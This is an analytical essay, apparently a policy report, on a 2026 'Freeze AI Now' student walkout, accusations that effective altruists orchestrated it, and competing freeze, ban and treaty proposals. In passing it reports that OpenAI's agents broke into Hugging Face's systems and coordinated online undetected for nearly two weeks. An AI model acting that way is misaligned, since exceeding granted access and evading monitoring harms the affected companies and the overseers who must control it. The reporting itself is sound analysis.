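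The 22 groups may not all share the fear of extinction. A moratorium on data centers would make it harder to train larger models, so Food & Water Watch could support a freeze without a view on superintelligence. The connection is looser for the nurses, because a hospital could misuse existing AI. The list does not show how much each partner contributed. Some may have brought members and staff, and others only their name.

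Fight for the Future, a digital-rights group known for campaigning against AI in surveillance and warfare, was not a partner, but its director, Evan Greer, explained how a group focused on present harms can share the AI safety advocates' concern. In the group's *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), issued two days after Amodei's call for a slowdown, Greer said people can't really trust anything "these self-interested billionaires say" but should believe them that the technology is dangerous. She wanted strict regulation that would hold companies accountable for harm they had already done and prevent future harm. On this view, a campaigner can oppose both surveillance today and catastrophe later, because the same companies are responsible for both and the same law could restrain them.

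### "Now" and 2030

The plan is hard to reconcile with the walkout's demand, "Freeze AI Now", because the promised rules would arrive more than three years later. *The anti-AI uprising is here* (Bright, 2026) quotes Coxon's earlier warning that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". If they are right, the law might take effect only after the disaster it was meant to prevent.

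Some campaigners expect even less time. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* profiles Laiba Rehman, a PauseAI volunteer in Britain who paused her astrophysics degree because she thinks AI could cause human extinction within two years. On her timetable, the plan would fail before the new president took office. Hubinger's estimate fits the plan better. If his 10% were spread evenly over the decade, roughly a third of the danger would fall before 2030, and the law could still reduce the rest. The danger is unlikely to be spread so evenly, but a late law could still be worth having.

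The organizers' public materials contain a partial answer. KQED said the pause was meant to give the public and Congress time to set guardrails on how companies develop and use AI. The freeze would then be an emergency measure, and the 2030 rules would permanently replace it. That order is coherent, but the plan includes no freeze, and no step before 2029 at which Congress, a president or the companies would stop anything. The walkout page does link to a press release about a bill from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. Making that bill an immediate goal would have brought the plan closer to the slogan.

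The long timetable seems deliberate. According to Hill Heat's notice, one topic of Aroneanu's September conversation was what a serious policy response would look like "on a 2029 horizon". The notice does not explain why he chose that horizon, but the political calendar is a likely reason. If the organizers think neither Trump nor the Congress elected in 2026 will pass a strong AI law, they could reasonably aim for the next opportunity and recruit people with the slogan "now" in the meantime. They could also point out that a large movement would be useful sooner if an accident or another public warning suddenly made Congress willing to act.

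The timetable is weak evidence that the organizers don't believe the warnings they quote, though critics might read it that way. People who sincerely expect a catastrophe often respond with ordinary politics. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) found that AI safety advocates in general were less open to drastic measures than the urgency of their beliefs would suggest. The coalition's breadth probably does more to explain the timetable. For a group mainly concerned with jobs, electricity bills or children's safety, a federal law in 2030 would be a quick success.

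## The case that the campaign serves effective altruism

The breadth of the coalition also makes some critics suspicious. They think that people in or near effective altruism want a law against superintelligence and have recruited nurses, students and climate groups to ask for it on their behalf. These critics belong to two camps that would take opposite sides on most AI bills. One distrusts AI companies and wants governments to deal with the harm the industry already does, while the other wants AI to advance faster and under fewer rules.

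### Critics of the AI industry

The strongest version of the industry critics' argument is that people who want to prevent extinction have money and staff but relatively few followers, because extinction seems remote and most complaints about AI concern everyday problems. They can attract more followers by campaigning on jobs and electricity bills, but when they bargain over a law, they will insist on limits to superintelligence and trade away the rest. Meanwhile, groups that have worked on the everyday harms for years lose donors, volunteers and press coverage.

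Wise quoted nobody making this argument at length. The word "skeptic" in the Protos story links to a 2 September post on Pivot to AI, David Gerard's blog about the AI industry's failures and exaggerations. The post's web address includes the words "astroturf fake anti-AI groups". That is a harsher charge than astroturfing alone, because "fake" implies that the groups don't really oppose AI, not just that they hide their sponsors.

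According to Émile Torres, a philosopher who once belonged to the part of EA most concerned with the far future, many effective altruists want someone to build superintelligence eventually, provided it is safe. Torres says they hope for an enormous future civilization, perhaps made up largely of digital minds, and would regard never reaching it as a catastrophe close to extinction. A nurse who walks out to keep software from making decisions about patients probably doesn't share that hope. The nurse and an effective altruist could march together for a freeze and then disagree completely about what should follow it. Six days after the walkout, in *Could AI-Assisted Hackers Shut Down the Internet?*, Torres (2026) promised readers an account of "how Effective Altruism is taking over the world". In the same newsletter, Torres warns of a potentially catastrophic wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks,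 so Torres objects to EA's aims and influence, not to alarm about AI in general.

Others in this camp object mainly to where the money goes. In *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, Greenwood (2026) asks readers to imagine that the United States had barely regulated drones. Instead of paying aviation experts to study collisions with passenger jets, it had paid recent graduates and bloggers to worry about superintelligent dogs that grow thumbs and fly drones into people. The comparison depends on the danger from advanced AI being equally absurd, but OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems two months before Greenwood wrote. AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates automated decision-making, makes a milder complaint. It takes long-term risks seriously but thinks superintelligence gets "outsized attention" when existing models already need governing.

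It is doubtful that a focus on extinction crowds out money for other AI problems, since a donor who gives out of fear of extinction would probably not otherwise have funded a campaign against biased hiring software. It is more plausible that it crowds out attention, because legislators have limited time. But in survey experiments published in 2025, with more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about catastrophic AI risks made members of the public more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms. The experiments did not measure what legislators or foundations do, so AlgorithmWatch could still be right about policy debates.

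The walkout itself is a poor example of crowding out. Public Citizen, National Nurses United and Food & Water Watch, which all work on present harms, joined it. Most of the topics planned for Boston were also issues these groups work on.

The charge that the campaign borrows people's anger has better support. AI safety advocates have openly discussed how to reach people who aren't moved by talk of extinction, and a critic could quote either of two articles as a description of the walkout. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the EA Forum, recommends starting with democratic control, on the grounds that companies and investors are shaping the rules for a technology that will affect everyone. This is very close to Irreplaceable's demand for "a say". Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* proposes that traditional safety advocates give up some control of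 their narrative to "harness" wider public feeling.

However, using students' anger is dishonest only if the group hides its purpose, and Irreplaceable did not hide its concern about extinction. Students may not have known that the group reportedly began at CAIS, but anyone who used the walkout page to find a local event could also read there that AI might kill everyone.

The prediction that the organizers will eventually trade away the everyday demands is harder to judge, because there is no bill yet. The coalition is supposed to write its agenda in 2027. If that agenda sets detailed limits on superintelligence but is vague about jobs, the critics will have been largely right. The partners have some protection because they can leave, and the coalition would be much less useful for passing a law without its unions and climate groups.

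### The charge of a manufactured movement

Those who want faster AI go further and claim that there would be little demand for a slowdown without EA money. David Sacks, the investor who advises President Trump on AI, made this argument almost a year before the walkout. According to Fortune (2025), he said that public distrust of AI was manufactured and cited research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies how people talk about technology. She had documented hundreds of groups that favor strict regulation of advanced AI or a moratorium on it, and traced much of their money to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

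Forlini (2026) reported in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that by September 2026 the administration was also attacking EA for promoting "doom", and that critics called the attacks a distraction from growing public concern.

The argument has three premises: that a few donors pay for most of the advocacy, that the groups they fund act together, and that the public would not otherwise want a slowdown. The first is close to the truth for organizations focused on extinction, but not for unions or environmental groups. There is some evidence for the second. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes an event of the Frame Fellowship, the program Ornstein later joined, where people who usually made videos about romance novels or tech tips got advice on explaining rogue AI. Most political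 causes organize persuasion in a similar way.

The third premise is the weakest. In the Quinnipiac poll, electric bills were the leading concern about local data centers, and people know what they pay for power without hearing it from a foundation. Coxon's resignation also seems to have moved opinion more than years of funded advocacy. According to polling by Blue Rose Research, the subject's importance to the public rose more in one week of September than in the previous year.

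Obsolete, a publication that covers the AI industry, argued that no astroturf campaign could get more than 100 million views in a day, because if one could, AI companies would have a better image. This is a reasonable argument about what money can buy, but it doesn't rule out planning, since Coxon could have had help with his announcement and still needed millions of strangers to find it worth sharing.

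### The Stanford Review's investigation

Nine days after the walkout, the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper that the investor Peter Thiel co-founded, published the most detailed attempt to show coordination. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) alleged a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. Wang claimed that people tied to EA exploited the Hugging Face break-in, an open letter by AI company employees and Coxon's resignation.

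Wang documents the origins of the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which, by Wang's count, 1,300 employees signed. It came out on 28 July, a week after OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI provided organizational support. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, joined the EA Forum in 2015, spoke at an EA conference in 2016 and was a director at the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025. Hedley also advises the Forecasting Research Institute, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving. Encode's listed supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Tallinn gives much of his money. It is fair to conclude that people with EA ties helped organize the letter.

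Some of the other links are much weaker. Longview received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund, but that fund collapsed in 2022, two years before the directorship Wang lists. Wang ties Guidelight's other leader, Steven Adler, to EA partly through a job at the Roots of Progress Institute. Wang calls the institute's founder, Jason Crawford, a "fellow effective altruist" without giving a source. Crawford is best known for promoting "progress studies", which looks for ways to speed up technological and economic growth, so his institute would be an unlikely source of opposition to AI. Adler also gave to a political committee funded mostly by a group that Anthropic funds. That shows a shared political preference, which is unsurprising in someone who wants AI regulation.

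The argument about Congress has a similar weakness. Two days after the disclosure, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced a bill to require a kill switch for AI systems, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced an AI bill of his own. Wang observes that Anthropic was the second-largest source of Lieu's campaign money and the largest source of Obernolte's. These rankings come from OpenSecrets, which counts donations from a company's employees and their families as well as its political committee. Lieu and Obernolte had also led the House's bipartisan task force on AI in 2024, so one would expect them to act first and an AI company to want their support most, whatever its views.

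Wang infers premeditation from these ties. A letter with 1,300 signatures a week after the news does suggest that someone had started preparing it earlier, but advocates often prepare proposals before an event makes them timely. OpenAI's own agents carried out the break-in, which no EA group could have scheduled. To show a plan, Wang would need messages, meetings or payments linking the letter, the bills and Coxon, but the evidence consists of job histories, donations and grants.

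The investigation also does little to connect the walkout to this network. Neither Guidelight nor Encode was among Irreplaceable's 22 partners. The letter's signatories wanted the government to help slow automated AI development, while the students demanded a freeze.

### Coxon's background and the tested messages

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularize the term "artificial general intelligence" and has spent decades trying to build it, argued more narrowly that Coxon was alarmed about AI before he ever worked on a leading model, and that he took the jobs to change the companies from inside (*Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, 2026). 80,000 Hours had long recommended such careers. The press had presented Coxon as a programmer who became alarmed by his own work.

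Goertzel's evidence varies in strength. In 2021, Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college for people who want to change politics. The college had reportedly received EA grants. According to the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates nonprofits, Coxon received $20,159 in 2022 from a scholarship program of Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Goertzel calls the exact figure "online gossip" because the records of individual recipients no longer seem to be public. Coxon also told *TIME* that he hoped to do work like that of the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of dangerous AI development.

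If Goertzel is right, Coxon's warning should count for somewhat less as evidence. Someone who changes their mind after working inside a company tells outsiders more than someone who expected a catastrophe before joining and still expects one after leaving. The same reasoning would apply to Hubinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organizations, before joining Anthropic. It would not apply to Altman, whom board members with EA ties helped remove from OpenAI for a few days in 2023.

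But holding a belief for longer does not make it less sincere, and Goertzel grants that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt". A 2022 scholarship is also poor evidence that anyone paid for or planned a resignation in 2026. The essay matters even less to the walkout, because Irreplaceable was already hiring and Coxon supplied only one of the seven quotations on its page.

Torres and Goertzel are unlikely allies. In a 2024 paper, Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru listed the ideologies they blame for the race to build artificial general intelligence. The list includes both EA and cosmism, a philosophy of expanding intelligence into space. Goertzel has written a manifesto on cosmism.

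Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team and runs the education company DeepLearning.AI, objects to organizations surveying the public to find whatever will turn people against AI. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Ng (2026) says he respects people who sincerely believe AI may cause extinction, though he strongly disagrees with them. He describes a large study by a British group, which found that warnings of extinction had mostly failed to persuade people. Warnings about AI in warfare and environmental damage worked better, and warnings about job losses and harm to children moved people to act.

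Ng wrote this months before Irreplaceable launched, but it is a good fit for the group's home page, which leads with everyday concerns. This is probably the best evidence for the critics' view of the campaign's message, but it is only a resemblance. Nobody has shown that Irreplaceable used the study, and organizers from unions and climate groups would have chosen much the same topics without it. Companies and candidates of every kind also test messages. Ng judges a group by whether it holds a consistent position or promotes whatever alarms people at the moment, and by October Irreplaceable had not existed long enough to be judged that way.

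The study also weakens Sacks's argument. If warnings of extinction mostly failed, the donors who paid for them cannot have created the public's distrust that way. Sacks would have to show that the same donors created the worry about jobs and electricity, which unions and local residents already had plenty of reason to feel.

### The campaign against AI safety advocates

Some of the people accusing AI safety advocates of running a funded influence campaign seem to belong to one themselves. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts on X from dozens of accounts, then sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling EA a "doomer cult" or tying AI safety to the "woke left". All nine rose sharply just after Coxon resigned. Many of the most active accounts belonged to the White House, the AI industry or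 political groups working for the industry. They included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Leading the Future, a political group the firm helps fund.

Johnston's article appeared in Model Republic, a publication of The Midas Project, which campaigns against what it considers misconduct by AI companies. Johnston founded the group and so has a side in this dispute, but he concedes points that a pure partisan would probably have left out. He writes that AI safety groups are well funded and deserve skepticism, and that some of the heaviest posters had no known industry ties. A few of those posters were on the left and dismissed the fears as industry hype.

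Johnston searched for particular attacks and then studied the accounts making them, so his data do not measure what share of all criticism came from the industry. Attacks would also be expected to rise suddenly after the biggest AI story of the year, even if nobody had coordinated them. His findings are much stronger evidence that industry-linked groups amplified the attacks than that they invented them.

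Two other reports point to organized spending on this side. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* reported that Innovation Council Action, a group with Sacks's blessing, planned to spend more than $100 million on Republicans in the midterms. In November, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* concluded that more than 80 influencers had probably been paid to promote mostly pro-industry articles, some of which attacked "AI doomers".

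This weakens the argument that funding exposes one side as insincere, because people who accept that argument would have to apply it to both sides. It doesn't refute Wang or Goertzel. Industry money doesn't make a claim about EA false any more than EA money makes a warning about AI false, and nothing in Johnston's analysis suggests that anyone paid either of them.

### From "linked to" to "serves"

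Both camps infer from the campaign's links to EA that it serves EA's ends. Serving EA's ends could mean that effective altruists direct the campaign. The ties to CAIS are a good reason to ask who made the decisions, but they do not establish who did.

The claim that the campaign serves effective altruism could also mean only that its success would give effective altruists something they want. This is easier to show, but it is a much weaker claim. A freeze would also give Food & Water Watch much of what it wants, and nobody calls the walkout a front for that group.

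Most of the 22 partners have no known link to EA, and several are much older than the movement. This is strong evidence against the idea that EA manufactured the whole coalition, but weaker evidence against the charge of borrowed anger, because critics who make that charge expect the partners to be independent and sincere. They would want to know who controls the budget and who will draft the agenda.

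People with links to EA also often work against its main institutions. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* notes that ControlAI, which lobbies politicians about extinction risk, devotes more than 500 words of its plan to criticizing Open Philanthropy. The same article discloses that Open Philanthropy is Transformer's main funder. If links to EA produced obedience, it would be hard to explain why Transformer reported this attack on its funder, or why the attack came from a group that shares the funder's fear of AI.

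A group on the right has drawn the same suspicion. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reported that effective altruists had a role in the origins of Humans First. The group gathered signatures from more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Steve Bannon, for a letter asking Trump to examine and approve the most powerful AI models before their release. Some other Trump allies wondered whether the group was astroturf. EA donors may be backing protest movements on both the left and the right, or people who worry about AI may be looking for allies wherever they can find them. Both could be true, and neither would mean that Bannon or the nurses had adopted EA's goals.

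It is also unclear whether effective altruists as a group want a freeze. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argues nearly the opposite of Sacks and Wang, claiming that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and that humanists should lead instead. The essay appeared in AI Frontiers, which CAIS launched in 2025. An outlet does not necessarily agree with its contributors, but the decision to run this essay makes it hard to describe the publication as loyal to EA.

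Financial interests also support this case. Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic, and critics have often suspected the company of wanting regulation that smaller competitors could not afford to follow. That theory fits Amodei's proposals better than the students' demand, since a freeze would also stop Anthropic from developing more advanced models.

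## The demand for a freeze and the case against it

Which companies a freeze would stop depends on what it covers, and the phrase "Freeze AI Now" doesn't specify that. Irreplaceable put the phrase on a petition and wrote beside it that "the people" should determine the future of AI, "not big tech CEOs". Beyond who should decide, the details of the demand have to come from how the organizers explained it to the press.

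Protesters in Boston wanted a national freeze on AI development, according to Boston 25 News. People could presumably keep using existing models. Congress would have to impose the freeze. KQED reported that the protesters wanted the pause to give lawmakers and the public time to set rules, which implies that it would end once those rules were in place. These statements leave open how good the rules would have to be and which work counts as AI development. Companies regularly update chatbots already on sale, and engineers use similar methods to build self-driving cars and predict the shapes of proteins. Someone who signed the petition could have wanted to stop all of this or only the few largest projects.

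The nuclear freeze movement, Irreplaceable's main historical example, had a definition behind its short slogan. *Freeze AI!* (Lovely, 2026) describes the four-page call that the defense analyst Randall Forsberg published in 1980. Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both accept a "ban on all further testing, production, and deployment" of nuclear weapons and their delivery vehicles. She thought most people avoided campaigns that depended on technical arguments or asked one side to act alone. That same year, in Massachusetts districts that Ronald Reagan carried, 59% of voters approved a freeze. The walkout's slogan is as simple as Forsberg's, but a national freeze on AI is the kind of one-sided measure she avoided.

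Stop the AI Race, one of the walkout's partners, makes a more exact demand. It wants the head of every major AI company to commit publicly to pausing work on frontier models, the most advanced ones, if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same. The novelist Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, admired this demand enough to join the group's July march, but would not have joined one about "AI BAD". But as the local news site SFist (2026) pointed out in March, the group had not been explicit about what a pause should accomplish, so it is hard to tell when one should end.

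### Three proposals with terms

Others have described in much more detail what a halt or slowdown would involve. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, summarizes the bill they announced on 3 September. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants a law to slow the leading companies down, but he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

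| | What it would stop | What sets it off | Enforcement | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The walkout's demand | Development of more advanced AI | An act of Congress, "now" | Left open | Rules from Congress and the public |
| The bill | Superintelligence permanently, "advanced" AI for a time | Passage of the bill | A new federal agency, up to 20 years in prison, a "corporate death penalty" | For the pause, a working agency with rules and model reviews |
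| The draft treaty | Large training runs and research toward superintelligence | A coalition led by the US and China | Chip tracking, inspections, sanctions and, if those fail, stronger measures | Proven safety methods, possibly after decades |
| Amodei's plan | Nothing outright | Each much stronger model | Audits, evaluators inside companies, government power to block risky training | A wait of 60 to 90 days per model |

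The bill is the closest of the three to what the students asked for. How much it would ban depends heavily on the definition of superintelligence. The summary includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, but most people who use the word mean something far more capable. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released a model called Astra, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the company's president thought it might qualify as artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI about as capable as a person at most mental work. Read literally, the permanent ban could therefore cover a product already on the market. The sponsors' press release, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, defines superintelligence more narrowly,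 as systems that "surpass human intelligence". The bill was still "forthcoming", so the sponsors could still choose either definition.

The summary does not define the "advanced" AI that the pause would cover, and the pause has no fixed length. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened a year after Congress created it and then needed more time to write rules, so a pause of two years or more seems likely. Companies often benefit when a regulator is slow to start, but this arrangement cleverly would make them desperate for the regulator to open. But a president who disliked the pause could end it early by appointing people who would approve weak rules.

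Sanders and Casar say they are holding the companies to their own promises. According to the press release, OpenAI said in 2025 that it would "halt further development" if its technology went beyond its ability to operate safely, and Meta and Anthropic made similar commitments. These commitments are a good answer to the complaint that a pause is outlandish, though a company that promised to stop under certain conditions may deny that they have been met. Common Dreams reported that a rival bill announced the same day, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would only have the government publish voluntary guidelines.

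Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would regulate AI models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, which avoids arguments about what counts as intelligence. The treaty would prohibit any training run above a trillion trillion operations (10²⁴) and require approval and monitoring for runs down to a hundredth of that size. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times the limit. People could keep using existing models, and companies could still build specialized systems such as self-driving cars, but nobody could train another general model with even as much computation as DeepSeek-R1.

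The treaty would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 top-end AI chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen of the chips the draft uses as its standard cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need very roughly two to five years to reach the prohibited scale, so a small company could own some without being able to cheat quickly. The halt would last until researchers had a years-long record of solving alignment problems. Few of the students who signed the petition were probably picturing a limit that was below the level of existing models and might last for decades.

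Amodei's plan would let companies keep developing more advanced AI but adds a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps to build a better one and the cycle gets faster. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Anthropic has already adopted a wait of 14 days, compared with the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants in law. Anthropic also postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Both delays are much shorter than the "extra year or two" Amodei wrote about in September.

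The AI Futures Project takes a position between Amodei's and MIRI's. According to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*, it wants the United States and China to agree to a verified slowdown that would delay superintelligence until 2040. Several companies in several countries would keep working toward superintelligence, slowly and in the open.

### If China carried on

The usual objection to a freeze is that rivals, above all China, would ignore it. Scher and colleagues want a much stricter halt than the students described, but they agree that this objection applies to any country stopping alone. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Even if both countries agreed to pause, someone else might catch up in a couple of years, so the treaty Scher and colleagues propose would eventually have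 to cover every country.

This is a serious problem for a national freeze. The United States could give up its lead and face the same danger from a Chinese system a little later. Defenders can reply that much of the pressure to race comes from American companies, and that followers have less to copy when the leaders stop. The bill also treats export controls as a way to prevent superintelligence abroad, since Chinese companies depend partly on foreign chips. Amodei wants to keep those controls too. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has disagreed with him about China all year, according to Parekh (2026), in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*.

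The objection has much less force against a joint halt. China's government has no obvious interest in a system that nobody can control, and it has begun to talk to Washington about the risks. Amodei says the White House is establishing a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is far less than a treaty with inspectors, but it is some evidence that the two governments can cooperate on AI.

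Amodei's first reason for rejecting a pause is that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". That is a reason not to stop alone, but not a reason to reject a halt that also bound China. To reject that, he has to rely on his other two reasons, that AI will bring great benefits and that companies can build it safely. Stop the AI Race's conditional pledge avoids the problem of stopping alone, because no company would have to pause until all the others agreed. But if one company in any country refused, none of the others would have to pause.

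### Checking that everyone had stopped

An agreement with China would be worth little if either side could break it in secret. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could detect large training runs because these need thousands of expensive, specialized chips from a few suppliers. Governments would track new chips from the factory and look for existing ones through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and spying. Inspectors would then visit the data centers to check what the chips were being used for.

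Restricting research would be harder. The number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling about threefold a year, according to Scher and colleagues. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run too small to require monitoring could produce a model as capable as one trained at the prohibited limit today. Inspectors would eventually have to search home computers. The treaty would therefore also ban research that makes training more efficient, which its drafters admit is "normally a bad idea". They think governments could monitor this research because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. This is the least convincing part of the proposal, since researchers can test ideas on far less equipment than it takes to train a leading model. The drafters also judged the treaty technically sufficient only if governments adopted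 it at once, and about a year of fast progress has passed since they wrote it.

An American freeze would be easier to check, because only a few companies train frontier models in the United States. Evaluators with the "employee-like access" that Amodei has promised could confirm that a training run had stopped. But companies do not always know what their own systems are doing. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that its agents had accessed the internet and were coordinating with one another. A large training run is harder to overlook than this kind of activity, because it occupies thousands of chips for weeks.

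In March, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had already proposed a moratorium on AI data centers, according to his office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Anyone could check that such a halt was being followed, because data centers are very hard to build in secret, but it would do nothing about existing ones.

The difficulty of verification is a good reason to start working on it before anyone agrees to a halt. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July asked for roughly this. In *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, Stan (2026) says they requested tools to slow AI if needed. A person can support developing such tools without having decided whether to use them.

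### What a delay would cost

Amodei, who began his career as a biologist, expects AI to bring enormous gains in medicine, science and the reduction of poverty. If he is right, during a freeze some people would die of diseases that better AI would have helped cure. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would mean forgoing benefits. Existing models would remain available and scientists could keep building specialized ones, which would reduce the loss, but it could still be very large over several decades.

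Supporters of a freeze answer that a delay postpones the benefits, while extinction would destroy them permanently. This is a strong argument for someone who shares Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade, provided the freeze would lower the risk. A pause without progress on safety would mostly postpone the danger. For someone who thinks the danger is negligible, even a short pause would delay the benefits for almost no gain. The length of the freeze matters as much as the probability of extinction. Two years of delay would be a small sacrifice for a substantial reduction in the risk, and thirty years would be a much larger one. The slogan gives no end date, so people who disagree about it may be imagining freezes of very different lengths.

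### Who would gain from the rules

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Sacks, the White House adviser who had called public distrust of AI manufactured, described Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic wants rules that serve its own interests. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals had met with little enthusiasm outside the company.

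The charge has some merit for auditors and resident evaluators, since a start-up would struggle to pay for them. But the waiting period would fall mainly on whichever companies had the strongest models, and Anthropic has begun by applying a version of it to itself. Investors don't seem to have minded. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news, although a few hours of trading is weak evidence.

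A freeze would stop the leading companies first, and smaller companies could catch up until they reached the limit. But it would also protect the leaders from being overtaken by something better, and they could keep selling their current models without spending billions on the next ones. A company that was ahead when a long freeze began could therefore do quite well. It would do less well under the bill if the ban covered existing models, as the "match or exceed" definition might.

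### Freezing "AI" as one thing

People with very different politics from Sacks's share the worry about entrenchment. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* that licensing and limits on computation can favor established companies, depending on how lawmakers design them. Their main objection is to the word "AI", which people use for chatbots, statistical methods, data centers and machines that don't exist. When protesters treat all of these as one thing, they make it seem like a single powerful agent with a will of its own, much as technology executives do when they warn of catastrophe. A protest against "AI" can therefore support the industry's account of itself and distract people from harms that particular companies are already causing.

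Luccioni and LaCroix cite the Hugging Face break-in as an example, arguing that talk of "rogue" agents made a security failure at OpenAI look like an unpredictable quirk of the technology. They have a point about responsibility, but the two descriptions are compatible, because a company can be negligent for releasing a system it could not control.

Their objection partly fits the walkout's slogan, "Freeze AI Now," which uses the broad term "AI" without qualification. Protesters in San Francisco applied the slogan to concerns ranging from water use to the power of technology companies. The organizers also relied on warnings from company insiders, a kind of testimony that Luccioni and LaCroix consider marketing.

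It fits badly in other ways. Irreplaceable blamed people, writing that those who build AI "are already stealing our work, destroying jobs", and one sign outside OpenAI's office read "We Didn't Elect Big Tech". Protesters who demand that executives stop are not treating the technology as an independent agent. Fear may help a company sell its current product, but a freeze would forbid the next one. The companies would benefit most if the public remembered the protesters' fear but Congress did not act on their demand for a freeze.

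Luccioni and LaCroix also think that superintelligence "may never come to fruition". AI systems already outperform human experts in many fields, so this is a weaker reason to dismiss a freeze than it was a few years ago. They are more convincing when they say that policies for "AI" in general will fail, but the draft treaty sets its limit in operations, so it doesn't depend on a general definition. They criticize that method too, saying that a US executive order with a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations was out of date almost as soon as it took effect. The treaty's limit is a hundred times lower, and governments could change it as training methods improved.

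The objection therefore applies more to the slogan than to the idea of a freeze. The organizers could answer much of it by specifying the kind of system they want stopped, as Stop the AI Race did when it asked for a pause in frontier models.

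## Whether paid organizers and unnamed donors make a protest astroturf

Whether a freeze is a good idea does not depend on who paid for the walkout. But the organizers also wanted the protest to show that many people support a freeze, and a crowd manufactured by a hidden sponsor would not show that.

### What scholars mean by astroturfing

*Inauthentic Authenticity* (Alloing, Fournier and colleagues, 2026) traces the word "astroturf" to Senator Lloyd Bentsen of Texas. As the story goes, Bentsen received many letters in 1985 opposing a tax increase on alcohol, and said that a Texan could tell grass roots from AstroTurf, a brand of artificial grass. It is unclear who wrote the letters. The liquor lobby may have written them all itself, paid other people to write them, or drafted them for real citizens to sign. People still use the word for all three practices, although citizens who signed a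 drafted letter may have agreed with it completely.

The word has not become much more precise since. Alloing and colleagues found 2,120 articles that used it, but only 41 were entirely about astroturfing, and there was no settled definition among them. Most researchers use the word to mean an attempt to make public support look larger than it is. Some also count any unreported funding of a citizens' movement by a business or political group.

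The sociologist Edward Walker defines astroturfing more narrowly, as a campaign that hides its sponsor while claiming to come from the public. His book *Grassroots for Hire* (2014) is about the consultants whom companies and other clients pay to mobilize citizens. These consultants often recruit real people, especially those already active in politics. So a campaign with sincere participants can still be astroturf if it hides its sponsor.

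Alloing and colleagues sort campaigns by whether the sponsor is open about its role and whether the participants are who they appear to be. A campaign that meets both criteria is a genuine mobilization. Friends of Glass, which presents itself as a movement of European citizens who favor glass bottles, has real supporters. But a public relations agency runs it for the bottle industry, and its website does not make that clear. Bell Canada fell short on both criteria in 2014, when it encouraged employees to post favorable reviews of its apps.

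Other useful questions about a political protest are whether anyone paid the participants, whether they believe what they say, and who sets the demands.

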